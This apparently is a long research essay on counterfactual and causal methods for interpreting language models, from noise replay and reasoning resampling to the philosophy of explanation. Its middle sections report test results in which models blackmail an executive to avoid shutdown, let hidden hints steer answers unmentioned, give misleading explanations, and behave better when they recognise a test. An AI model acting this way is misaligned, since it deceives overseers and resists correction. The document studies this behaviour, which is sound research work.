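The quantity I is the information, in nats (about 1.44 bits each), that the tool gives about the new decision beyond what the agent already has. If I is 0.02, the tool can't raise accuracy by more than √0.01, or 10 percentage points. If the tool only repeats what the agent could learn from the decisions and the explanation, I is zero and the tool can't help.

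Planted rules and behaviours may be easier or harder to detect than natural ones, so Karvonen and colleagues used unexpected behaviours that models showed without special training. An agent read a conversation and predicted whether a particular edit to the prompt would change how often the behaviour occurred. It could also use one of three tools for reading activations: an activation oracle, a sparse autoencoder, or a model that describes activations in words. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions. This held for agents based on models from three companies.

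The tools' output usually included both the part of the prompt affected by the edit and the behaviour, but not whether one caused the other. The natural-language descriptions made the causal link explicit for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues didn't let the agent use steering or activation patching, which would have brought it close to running the experiment itself.

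## Counterfactual questions about a single output

Forecasts of what a prompt edit does usually concern many runs of a model, but people also ask about a single existing output. After a chatbot gives a harmful answer, for instance, its developer may want to know whether it would have refused if one sentence had been missing from the prompt. If random sampling is off, the developer can find out by running the model again without that sentence. But most chatbots sample their tokens at random, and then the question has no definite answer until someone decides what to hold fixed.

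### What the probabilities leave open

Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and on one occasion it answered yes. Deleting a sentence from the prompt lowers the probability of yes to 0.3. How likely is it that the model would have answered yes on that occasion without the sentence?

Running the model afresh on the shorter prompt gives 0.3, but this ignores the fact that it did say yes. To use that fact, we have to keep the same noise, meaning the random numbers behind the original answer. Imagine 100 equally likely settings of the noise. With the full prompt, 60 of them produce a yes, and with the shorter prompt, 30 do. The answer depends on how many of the 30 are among the original 60:

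| Overlap between the two groups | Settings in both | Probability of yes, given the original yes |
|---|---|---|
| as large as possible | 30 | 30/60 = 0.5 |
| the same as if the two draws were independent | 18 | 18/60 = 0.3 |
| as small as possible | 0 | 0/60 = 0 |

If p is the probability of yes before the change and q the probability after it, the possible range is

max(0, p + q − 1)/p ≤ P(yes after the change | yes before) ≤ min(p, q)/p

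which is 0 to 0.5 here. Repeating the model a million times with each prompt would measure 0.6 and 0.3 more precisely, but would not narrow this range. The missing information is how the program turns noise into a token.

### The Gumbel-max scheme

One way of sampling makes this step explicit. It takes its name from the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer tail on the right, and works as follows:

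1. The network gives each possible token t a score, such as the logarithm of its probability, log p(t).
2. The program draws a separate random number u(t) for each token from the Gumbel distribution. (If r is a random number between 0 and 1, then −log(−log r) has this distribution.)
3. It picks the token with the largest total, log p(t) + u(t). Over many draws, each token wins with exactly the probability the network gave it.
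4. To answer a counterfactual question, someone makes the change, computes the new scores, adds the same u(t) as before and again picks the largest total.

In the example, yes wins at first if u(yes) − u(no) is greater than log(0.4/0.6), or about −0.41. After the change, it wins only if the difference is greater than log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. Any noise that meets the second condition also meets the first, so the overlap is as large as possible, and the probability that yes still wins is 0.3/0.6 = 0.5. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that this kind of counterfactual always makes the observed token more probable, in this case 0.5 instead of 0.3.

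The answer is a probability only because we don't know the noise. If someone had saved the noise values, and they were u(yes) = 1.5 and u(no) = 0.1, the totals after the change would be 0.30 for yes and −0.26 for no, so the model would still have output yes. If u(yes) had been 0.2 instead, it would have output no.

*Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) saves the state of the random number generator at every token, which takes little memory. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) gives a method for texts whose noise wasn't saved. For each token in the text, the method draws a plausible winning total, then draws lower totals for every other token in the vocabulary. Subtracting the network's scores from these totals leaves noise that could have produced the text. Repeating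 this gives a range of possible counterfactual texts.

Other samplers produce the same probabilities but different counterfactuals. One common method lays the tokens end to end on a line from 0 to 1, gives each a length equal to its probability, and picks a random point. Suppose red, blue and green have probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, and the model output blue, so the point was between 0.2 and 0.6. If a change makes the probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, red covers everything up to 0.6, so the same point would certainly have given red. Under the Gumbel-max scheme, the model would have output blue or red with equal probability.

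Ravfogel and colleagues defend their choice as simple and long used in research on human decisions. Chatzi and colleagues like that the scheme changes a token only if some other token has become relatively more likely, but they acknowledge other researchers' argument that this property suits only some applications. The choice is less open to dispute for an answer that a real system has already given, because the relevant sampler is the one the system used.

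### Replaying the noise in real models

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a short story about Captain Lyra, who finds a golden island and loses everything. They renamed the captain Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With new sampling noise, the story diverged from the original after a few words. With the original noise, it stayed almost the same until the captain reached the island, where she wished for her lost love to return and he did. Deleting the word "trusty" from the description of her ship changed only the last few words. In the runs that reused the original noise, the edit alone caused the differences.

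They also looked for bias by having the model invent census records for fictional people. They then changed a person's sex and regenerated the record with the same noise. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, but when their sex was changed, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell, and most women's stayed the same or rose. Fresh samples would also have revealed an average effect of sex, but not how the change affected each record.

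Ravfogel and colleagues used the method to test whether supposedly narrow changes to a model affect anything else. They edited the weights of GPT2-XL so that it would place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris, and made another edit to place koalas in New Zealand instead of Australia. They also steered models towards honesty or a different gender, and compared Llama 3 with a version trained to follow instructions. For each change, they had the original model complete 500 sentences from the first few words of random Wikipedia sentences, then inferred the noise and regenerated the text with the changed model. A perfectly narrow edit would have left nearly all of these sentences unchanged.

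Even the two factual edits, which changed the least, altered about 10–15% of the text. Instruction training altered more, as expected of a method meant to have broad effects, but so did steering, which is often presented as precise. These percentages exaggerate the change in the model itself, because one different token alters the prompt for every token after it, and the differences accumulate.

The edit often failed on sentences about the Louvre, and it also changed details it should have left alone. Of 75 regenerated sentences, 54.6% put the museum in Rome and the rest still put it in Paris. In one sentence, a museum founded in Paris in 1308 by a Bernard le Gendre became one founded in Rome in 1108 by a Pope Hadrian.

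Replaying noise is also a way to edit text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) takes a piece of student writing, changes the target score in the prompt and replays the noise to show how similar work might read at a different score. The method is weaker on long texts because the noise is tied to positions in the text. If a change adds one word early on, the noise that helped determine a character's name may now affect a different word, such as a verb.

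### Resampling a chain of reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. To find out which sentences made a difference, *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) cuts the reasoning off just before a sentence, lets the model continue many times, and compares the outcomes with those of continuations that keep the sentence. Each continuation uses fresh noise, so the comparison shows how the sentence changes the probabilities of different outcomes, which is knowledge from the middle rung. It doesn't show what the original run would have produced without the sentence.

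They applied this to a well-known test in which a model reads a company's emails and learns that an executive is about to shut it down and is having an affair. Models sometimes blackmail the executive, and their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations". Such a sentence doesn't by itself show that a drive for self-preservation caused the blackmail.

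The researchers took 20 such chains of reasoning from each of four models and generated 100 continuations per sentence. A model may express a deleted idea again later, so they kept resampling until the idea no longer reappeared. Ideas about self-preservation disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them had almost no effect on what the model did. Removing sentences about planning the blackmail had a larger effect.

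This is evidence against taking the stated motive at face value, but Macar and colleagues don't claim that the models lack such a motive, since a network could represent one without writing it down. The comparison also doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the idea, because it uses only continuations in which the idea never returned, and these may differ from the rest in other ways.

The study also found that a replacement sentence's effect depends on whether the model wrote it. Handwritten sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns hardly changed the rate of blackmail, and the text that followed often did not reflect them. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, in some cases eliminating blackmail. A sentence the model did not write can put it in an unnatural situation, much like a combination of activations that no real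 input produces.

A sentence can also predict the outcome almost perfectly while barely affecting it. When Qwen3-8B assessed job applications, 99% of the chains of reasoning that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" ended in a rejection. But the earlier text had already determined the decision, and the sentence had only a tiny effect.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step in solutions to mathematics problems. Let s be the text so far and a the next step. If V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original answer from s, and Q(s, a) the probability once it has added the step, then the importance of the step is

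A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Each probability was estimated from 50 continuations. In one solution, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake. The probability didn't change the first time, but the second time the model found a sign error in a point's coordinates, and the probability rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models that read the solutions to identify the important steps did better than a simple baseline but missed much of what the experiments revealed. Training a model for this task helped a lot with solutions that ended in a wrong answer, but much less with those that ended in a right one.

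Many reasoning steps make no difference because the model has already settled on an answer. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (Scalena, Candussio et al., 2026) found that reasoning models often switch from temporary guesses to a stable answer in a single step, well before they finish writing. Ending the reasoning there shortened it by up to 55% with hardly any loss of accuracy. Deleting one step can also fail to reveal its importance, because a model can often recover the answer from the remaining steps (*Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, 2026).

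Resampling can even trace an influence that the reasoning never mentions. Macar and colleagues gave a model multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's opinion, and chose 40 cases in which it gave the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then copied sentences from the start of its reasoning into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue. The model gave the hinted answer more often as they copied more sentences, and the increase was usually gradual. The hint had biased many small decisions, so a monitor looking for a single false statement might find nothing.

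### Checking a model's stated reasons

If a model's explanation gives a patient's age as the reason for a heart disease diagnosis, changing the age should tend to change the diagnosis. The tests in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, described earlier, rely on this principle. Reading a model's explanations raised observers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points.

But between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, were highly misleading: all five observer models guessed wrong after reading them. For example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving to kill four women. It chose not to swerve, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the sexes were swapped, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

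Most of these cases were more ordinary than the concealed bias they resemble. When models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were about 1.4 times as common if the altered question changed the person's education, and no more common if it changed their sex, race or age. The models may simply have been poor at describing how they used the most relevant facts.

Random sampling also limits what the test can show. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) warns against treating a single run as definitive, because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used one answer per question. If a model would say yes to an altered question 60% of the time, an observer with a perfect explanation still couldn't predict a single answer with more than 60% accuracy.

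Karvonen and colleagues ran each version of a prompt 30 times in their main evaluation, which avoids most of this problem. They also trained two models to explain their own behaviour, using explanations based on such experiments. The larger model's accuracy at recognising when a planted hint had determined its answer rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. For other behaviours, the trained explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident predictions that were often wrong.

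### Pairs of texts that differ in one concept

Testing the effect of a concept such as "bad food" requires two texts that differ only in that concept. In 2022, Eldar Abraham, Karel D'Oosterlinck and colleagues released CEBaB, a collection of restaurant reviews in which people had rewritten the comments on one aspect of the visit, such as the food or the service. If a model gives the original review a 0.7 probability of being positive and a version with worse food 0.2, the edit lowered the probability for that review by 0.5.

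We can observe how the model responds to the two texts, but pairing them involves a guess about what the diner would have written after a worse meal. A diner who had bad food might also have been harsher about the service.

Human edits are expensive, so researchers later had language models write the edits. This let them test many more concepts but introduced new errors. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* reports that one automatic method produced medically inconsistent descriptions of breast cancer patients. It also argues that changing one concept at a time misses the effects of combinations. It therefore uses pairs of real records that differ in at most two facts. These records are more realistic than edited ones, but when two facts differ and the answer changes, the pair doesn't show which fact was responsible.

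### Which counterfactuals can anyone verify?

Joshi and colleagues say that counterfactual claims about language models "remain largely unverifiable without controlled supervision". They mean claims about what a model would have output on the same prompt if something had been changed. But a developer can return to exactly the same starting point, make the change and see what happens, which a doctor can't do with a patient.

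They object that activation patching makes the change without first inferring the background factors. In their example, a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and someone asks what it would have said if the activations at layer 5 had been those for the Colosseum. But the background factors here are just the prompt and any sampling noise. If the developer has saved both, they have nothing to infer and only need to rerun the network with the new activations. Joshi and colleagues say it is an open question when patching amounts to a true counterfactual. It does at least when the change is fully specified and everything else that enters the computation stays the same.

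This covers many useful questions, such as whether the model would have refused without a certain sentence, with a certain activation set to zero, or after an edit to its weights. The person asking must still specify what else may change as a result. In the invented census, for example, changing a person's sex can change their occupation, which then changes their income. Chatzi and colleagues answered two different questions by measuring the effect on income with occupation free to change and with it held fixed.

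Verification also depends on access to the noise and the sampler's code. An ordinary user of a commercial chatbot has neither, so in the yes-or-no example they can establish only that the probability lies between 0 and 0.5. Extra assumptions could narrow this range. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (Chen and Du, 2025) studies assumptions, including limits on how noise can enter a system's equations, that are strong enough to settle every counterfactual question about the system. A developer doesn't need such assumptions because they can read the code. But even a developer can rerun only the computer's part of an event. If a chatbot persuaded someone to make a bad investment, no rerun will show what that person would have done after a different answer.

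The claim by Joshi and colleagues is much stronger for changes described in human terms. Suppose someone asks whether a model would have given the same sales pitch if it had been honest. To test this, they have to turn "honest" into a change to particular activations, and there may be several ways to do that. They could find one direction by comparing true statements with false ones, and another by comparing frank replies with evasive ones. If the change along the first direction removes an exaggerated claim from the pitch and the change along the second leaves it in, each result is correct for the change that was made, but they still don't know whether the model would have given the same pitch if it had been honest.

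Joshi and colleagues explain why labeling a direction "honesty", for example, can be unreliable. Researchers choose the label by comparing sets of texts, and if the honest texts are also more formal, the same direction could just as well be called "formality". The same problem arises with "intent" and with beliefs. With the noise fixed, Ravfogel and colleagues could determine exactly how their edit to the weights changed a given sentence. But the edited model still often put the Louvre in Paris, so they couldn't say what the model would have written if it had believed that the museum was in Rome.

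Some of the most important safety questions are counterfactual questions about a single output. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of whether a model behaved well because it recognised a test without mentioning it. This is hard to check because editing the prompt to remove signs of a test also changes the situation, and steering against "test awareness" assumes that someone has found the right direction in the model's activations.

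Researchers can try several reasonable versions of the change. Joshi and colleagues recommend checking whether a label holds up across different comparison sets, including some that separate honesty from formality. If every version that passes this check removes the exaggerated claim, the answer doesn't depend much on how the researchers defined honesty. If the versions give different results, the researchers need a more precise question before another rerun can help.

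## Whether an explanation must name causes

Someone who can predict that a model will refuse a request may still be unable to explain why. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1940s about whether prediction and explanation differ in this way. Most of their examples involve storms, shadows and diseases, but the arguments apply to neural networks with little change.

### Laws, barometers and flagpoles

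In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (1948), Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim argued that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. In both, we deduce an event from at least one general law and facts about the case. For example, all gases expand when heated at constant pressure, and someone heated the gas in this balloon at constant pressure, so it expanded. The deduction is an explanation if we already know that the gas expanded, and a prediction if we don't.

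The law has to be more than a coincidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, contrast the law about gases with the statement that all members of the Greensbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why any particular member is bald.

Hempel and Oppenheim's view usefully rules out explanations made up afterwards. Anyone who claims to know why a model refused a request should have been able to predict the refusal from the same information. But the view also seems to count every prediction from a reliable rule as an explanation, and the best-known objections are cases where this is hard to accept.

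A sharp drop in a barometer's reading helps to predict a storm but doesn't explain it, because low air pressure causes both. In the models that Li and colleagues trained to turn statements into questions, one type of attention head was like the barometer. Models with this type of head were much more likely to follow the main-clause rule, but removing its attention pattern hardly changed what they did. In the bracket networks, the heads that predicted the nesting rule did so while working against it, just as a street with many fire engines has probably suffered a lot of fire damage even though the engines reduced it.

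The comparison with the barometer is uncertain. We know from physics that barometers don't cause storms, but removing a head from a network may have no visible effect because backup components compensate for it. Li and colleagues themselves warn that an ablation with no effect is only weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

A defender of Hempel and Oppenheim could reply that the rule about barometers is not a genuine law, since barometers sometimes break. The philosopher Sylvain Bromberger's flagpole example avoids this reply. If the sun is at an angle θ above the horizon, a flagpole of height h casts a shadow of length

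s = h / tan θ

With the sun at 45°, a 10-metre pole casts a 10-metre shadow, and the pole's height explains the shadow's length. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's angle. This deduction uses the same laws of optics and is just as certain, but the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is 10 metres tall.

Deductions about networks can also go from effects to causes. If every prompt produces different activations at some layer, someone with the weights could in principle work out the prompt from the activations. They would then know what the user typed, but the activations wouldn't explain why the user typed it.

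Some facts also explain an event but would have been a poor basis for predicting it. Paresis, a form of brain damage, occurs only in people with untreated syphilis, but most of them never develop it. Michael Scriven pointed out in 1959 that syphilis explains a patient's paresis even though a doctor who knew about the infection would have predicted that the patient would not develop paresis. Similarly, suppose a developer adds a sentence to a chatbot's instructions, and the rate of some harmful reply rises from zero to one in 100. The added sentence explains each harmful reply, but the best prediction for any one conversation would still have been a harmless reply.

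### What would have happened otherwise

James Woodward's *Making Things Happen* (2003) accounts for all these cases. According to Woodward, an explanation shows how the outcome depends on other things, so we can work out what would have happened if they had been different. In causal explanations, the relevant differences are those made by interventions. If someone pushes the barometer's needle down by hand, the weather doesn't change. If someone saws a metre off the flagpole, its shadow gets shorter, but shining a lamp on the shadow doesn't change the pole.

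The relationship only has to hold under some range of interventions, and a wider range makes the explanation deeper. It doesn't have to be a law without exceptions, so on Woodward's account, syphilis can explain a patient's paresis, which would not have developed without the infection.

On this account, people can often explain what a network does without looking inside it. For instance, the model Gemma almost stopped misreading a piece of code when researchers renamed two variables, so the original names explained most of the errors. Similarly, none of Li and colleagues' one-layer bracket networks learned the nesting rule, while many with two or three layers did. The researchers chose the number of layers and trained networks with every combination of settings, so this was an experiment. It supports the claim that a two-layer network would not have learned the rule with only one layer. The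 second layer is therefore part of the reason the network could learn the rule, while the attention head is evidence of which rule it learned.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter, and count something as a mechanistic explanation only if it traces a continuous, step-by-step chain of causes inside the model. They cite Woodward in support, but Woodward's account doesn't require such a chain. A step-by-step account lets people answer more questions, such as what would happen if someone damaged a particular layer. That is a good reason to prefer it when those questions matter, but not a reason to deny that the variable names explain Gemma's errors.

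Their framework also helps to show why general standards of good science can't replace a requirement about causes. They list several "explanatory virtues", including these two:

- Accuracy is the probability that an explanation E gives to the data used to develop it, P(x_old | E).
- Fruitfulness is the probability it gives to data that became available later, P(x_new | E).

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value simplicity. "Storms follow falling barometers" could do well on all three criteria, and so could a correlation between a head and a rule. The only reason they don't count these as mechanistic explanations is that they separately require a causal mechanism.

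Not every explanation names a cause. A network that judges whether brackets are correctly nested using only the numbers of opening and closing brackets must give the same answer to `(()())` and `())(()`, because both contain three of each. Only the first is correctly nested, so no such network can follow the nesting rule. This explanation is mathematical rather than causal, because no intervention could make the counts differ while leaving the two strings as they are. Woodward allows for explanations like this, and gives the example of planetary orbits, whose stability depends on the number of dimensions of space. The claim that explanations must name causes is therefore too strong in general. It is much more plausible when the question is why a particular trained network gave a particular answer, since that depends on facts that could have been otherwise.

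### A fully known microprocessor

If explanation usually requires causes, enough experiments might eventually provide an explanation. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this idea in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), using a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and games consoles, and studied it with the methods neuroscientists use on brains. They treated three video games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

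In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", researchers disabled each of a chip's 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether each of three video games still ran. The experiment resembled a brain lesion study, but was far more thorough than anyone could manage on an animal. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling any one of the rest stopped only one or two games. A researcher who knew nothing about computers might therefore conclude that some transistors were specific to *Donkey Kong*.

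These results are causal knowledge, and someone could use them to predict what would happen if a given transistor failed during *Donkey Kong*. But the transistors are not specific to that game. They form parts of simple circuits, such as ones that add numbers, and only one of the games happened to depend on a certain circuit. The lesions did not reveal this, and they would be little help in predicting which transistors a fourth game would depend on.

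Passive recordings were misleading in a similar way. The activity of some transistors was closely related to the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, just as some brain cells respond to particular sights, but signaling brightness wasn't their function. Jonas and Kording also tried other standard methods, including ones that look for patterns across many recordings. These methods found real features of the chip, such as its clock signal, but did not produce anything close to an engineer's description of how it works.

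Jonas and Kording's experiments show that someone can know many causal facts about a system without understanding it. This is consistent with Woodward's account, because each lesion lets us answer only one narrow question about what would have happened. An engineer's description in terms of adders, memory and instructions lets us answer a huge number of such questions, including ones about programs that nobody has written yet.

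The experiment is weaker evidence against interventions in general. Jonas and Kording disabled transistors without first proposing what they did. If they had proposed that a certain group of transistors adds two numbers, they could have changed the inputs and checked the sum, much as interchange interventions test a proposed algorithm in a network. Coming up with the proposal is the difficult part. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, suggest that studying behaviour can help, because the unusual cases in which a system fails are often clues to its algorithm. They also argue that a network need not have one correct division into parts. Biologists can treat the firing of a nerve cell as a single step or explain it in terms of channels in the cell's membrane, depending on what they want to know.

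Researchers who study neural networks are in much the same position. They can inspect and change every part of a network, but as Ayonrinde and Jaburi note in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), this doesn't immediately lead to a high-level understanding.

### How often claims go beyond the evidence

"*Donkey Kong* transistor" is a misleading name for a correct result. In the audit of 50 papers mentioned earlier, Joshi and colleagues tried to measure how often something similar happens in research on how neural networks work internally. They found that about half the claims could be read as stronger than the evidence, but this result depends heavily on their method.

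They took 186 claims from papers published between 2021 and 2026. They did not choose the papers by a formal sampling scheme. Claude Opus 4.5 did the main rating, with human oversight, using a codebook that assigns both methods and words to the three rungs of Pearl's hierarchy. Training a probe is on the first rung, for example, and activation patching is on the second. Among the words, "predicts" is on the first rung, "mediates" on the second, and "encodes" and "computes" on the third. The gap for each claim is

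gap = max(0, rung of the claim − rung of the method)

If researchers train a probe and conclude that the model "encodes" sentiment, the gap is 3 − 1 = 2. Of the 185 claims that could be scored, 86 had no gap, 76 had a gap of one rung and 23 had a gap of two. Gaps were about as common in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space doesn't explain them. They were most common in papers on finding circuits. Papers about practical applications had fewer, since they tended to report how well a method worked instead of what the model "represents".

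Seven language models, including Opus 4.5, rated all the claims again with the same codebook. They found a gap in 34.4% to 65.6% of the claims, depending on the model. Opus 4.5 found one in 41.9%, compared with 53.5% in the main rating, where it had more tools and human guidance.

Joshi and colleagues measured agreement between the models with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.66 for the rung of the method but only 0.56 for the rung of the claim, below the 0.6 standard they had set in advance. Agreement was lowest for the confidence ratings, with an alpha of 0.11. The main rater had given lower confidence ratings to claims with larger gaps, but with so little agreement, this pattern may reflect that particular model more than the claims.

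The codebook puts "encodes" on the third rung, but the checklist that Joshi and colleagues offer to other researchers puts "X encodes Y" on the first. A rater who followed the checklist would find no gap between a successful probe and the claim that a model encodes something. Many researchers use "encodes" in this weaker sense.

The audit therefore doesn't establish that half the claims in the field are exaggerated, and Joshi and colleagues warn against using it to dismiss the findings. One paper in their sample claimed to have fully worked out a network's algorithm. They scored this claim as a gap, although several other groups had replicated the result. The disagreement among raters does support the more modest conclusion that readers can easily take the field's standard vocabulary to mean quite different things.

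### The instrumentalist's case

An instrumentalist, who judges a concept by how well it predicts, may wonder why it matters whether an explanation names causes. Li and colleagues take an instrumentalist view of their own work, citing the French physicist Pierre Duhem. They treat nesting as part of a scientific model of the network and are satisfied if they can infer it from the traces it leaves.

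The history of science gives this view some support. In the 1820s, Augustin-Jean Fresnel worked out how much light a glass surface reflects by assuming that light was a vibration in an invisible substance, the ether. Physicists later abandoned the ether, but they still use Fresnel's equations. Anyone who had judged the theory only by its predictions would not have had to retract anything. Research on neural networks also gives the view some support, since rival causal accounts often fit the same experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi mention two research groups that studied how networks learn the same algebraic task and proposed contradictory mechanisms.

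Instrumentalism is a view about what science should aim for, and it doesn't imply that predictions are explanations. Duhem wrote that a physical theory is a system for representing experimental laws as simply, completely and exactly as possible, not an explanation. An instrumentalist can therefore agree that a barometer doesn't explain storms, but care more about forecasting storms than explaining them.

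The dispute is also less sharp for networks than it was for physics. Duhem was writing about things nobody could observe directly, whereas researchers can inspect every activation in a network. But it remains uncertain whether a concept like "honesty" or "nesting" is a good description of what the activations do. Joshi and colleagues hold that evidence can only narrow the possibilities to a group of descriptions that the available experiments can't tell apart, and they don't insist on finding the one true description. They compare this to two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

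A predictive sign can also lead to an explanation. A falling barometer is evidence of low pressure, which explains the storm even though the barometer doesn't. Similarly, a head that tracks nesting can be evidence that a network follows the nesting rule. If it does, we can explain why it rejected `())(()` by pointing to the bracket that closes too early, and check this by moving the bracket and running the network again. Li and colleagues' correlation is useful for finding this explanation even though the head is not part of it.

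### Pragmatic interpretability and its critics

Many people who study networks care less about explanation than about preventing harm. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. The team was disappointed with the progress of that approach, and found that most existing techniques worked poorly with the long reasoning and complex environments of current models. It now starts with a goal that would help make advanced AI safe, which it calls a North Star, and then picks a "proxy task" to measure progress towards it. One such task might be to discover a goal that researchers have deliberately hidden in a model.

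This approach can produce useful results quickly. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the post, gives an example. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in one test, but the rate rose to 8% when researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests from the model's activations. The review considers the 8% figure more believable than zero.

The 8% figure illustrates Joshi and colleagues' objection that success on a proxy task is informative only if it rules out accounts that would also succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. Subtracting the direction may have stopped the model from recognising the test, and so revealed how it would behave in real use. Or it may have made the model less careful in general, in which case the figure is weak evidence about real use. If a researcher considers these two accounts equally likely, and both predict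 a rise to about 8%, then observing the rise leaves the probability of each at one half, however many times the same test is repeated.

The researcher could instead subtract the direction in ordinary conversations that the model doesn't mistake for tests. The first account predicts that its behaviour will hardly change there. If the second gives this result only a one-in-ten chance, then seeing it raises the probability of the first account to

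0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) ≈ 0.91

Joshi and colleagues are right that success on a proxy task isn't enough, but their objection is weaker as an argument that researchers must identify the causes inside a model. Any evidence that distinguishes between the rival explanations will do, and outputs alone can provide it. OpenAI forecast most large changes in misbehaviour by replaying conversations, without identifying a mechanism. This worked because the conversations closely resembled real use. Differences between rival explanations also matter only if they affect the task at hand. Dozens of circuits fit the small XOR network, but someone who only wants to predict its outputs doesn't need to choose between them.

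Joshi and colleagues partly accept this, since they say that different tasks require different degrees of identification. Sorting inputs into two classes requires less than steering, which requires less than editing a single fact. Because the requirement depends on the task, their position is fairly close to Nanda's.

Identifiability theory can help researchers choose which cases to test. According to this theory, a method can't separate sentiment from topic if the two always change together in its training texts, so researchers should include texts in which only one of them changes. This advice addresses a problem that *Balancing Rigor and Utility* also raises, that the pragmatic approach doesn't explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking its goal. But an identifiability theorem holds only under its assumptions, which researchers still have to check for the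 model they are using.

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that a field that supports only research with a clear use may miss the most important discoveries, since Newton and Darwin could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. This is a reason to value explanations that no current task requires, but it doesn't help researchers decide which ones to look for.

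### Laws about averages

Researchers may be able to explain neural networks without tracking each neuron, much as physicists explain the pressure of a gas without tracking each molecule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) argue in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* that a theory of this kind is already emerging. They call it learning mechanics and expect it to consist of mathematical laws about quantities that summarise a whole network, such as its average error.

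One example concerns the sharpness of the loss, which measures how steeply the loss curves as the weights change. Researchers trained several types of network with different learning rates η, which set how far the weights move at each step. When each step used all the training data, the sharpness rose to about 2/η and then stayed near that value.

Part of the reason is simple. Suppose the loss depends on one weight x as ½λx², where λ is the sharpness. The slope is λx, so one step of training changes x to

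x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x

If the learning rate η is 0.1 and the curvature λ is 15, each step multiplies x by −0.5, and x approaches the minimum at zero. If λ is 25, each step multiplies x by −1.5, so x swings by larger and larger amounts. The swings grow when λ exceeds 2/η, which is 20 here. In a real network, the curvature isn't constant, and the growing swings push the weights towards a region where the loss is less sharp before training can diverge. Researchers still lack a quantitative explanation of why sharpness rises in realistic networks.

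This account is causal, although it doesn't mention any neuron or circuit. It meets Woodward's standard because it predicts that halving the learning rate will double the sharpness at which the network settles, and experiments with different learning rates have confirmed the pattern.

Scaling laws are a harder case. They often have the form

L = kC^(−α)

where L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and k and α are constants fitted to data. If α is 0.05, ten times as much computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89. Simon and colleagues compare such laws to those of Kepler and Boyle, which scientists discovered as regularities and only later understood. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows why the loss follows a power law or can reliably calculate α in advance for realistic networks. Proposed explanations include the structure of the data and the way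 networks pack many features into a limited number of activations.

Whether a scaling law explains anything depends on the question and on where the data came from. If a developer trains models of the same type with different amounts of computing power, the curve shows what a change in computing power does. It can explain why one of these models has a lower loss than another, just as Boyle's law can explain why the pressure of a gas doubled when someone halved its volume. But because of the confounding between developers described earlier, a curve fitted to models from many companies may only summarise a trend, even if it looks exactly like the first curve.

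Even the curve from the controlled experiment explains very little. The developer can't use it to predict how the loss would change with different training data, because any effect of the data is hidden in the fitted constants. Kepler's laws had the same limitation. They describe how long each planet takes to orbit the Sun, but Newton's theory was needed to work out how those times would change if the Sun were heavier.

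Some critics of mechanistic research think higher-level explanations are the only realistic ones. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that meteorologists don't predict the weather by tracing every molecule, and argues that any account of terabytes of weights short enough for a person to understand would leave out the unusual cases that matter most for safety. It recommends studying patterns of activity across many neurons instead. But the methods it favours include changing those patterns to make a model more honest, so they also rely on causes, though at a higher level.

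The problem of unusual cases is at least as serious for laws about averages. A scaling law can help a company decide how large a model to train, but it can't explain why the finished model gave one user dangerous medical advice, any more than Boyle's law can explain the path of a single molecule.
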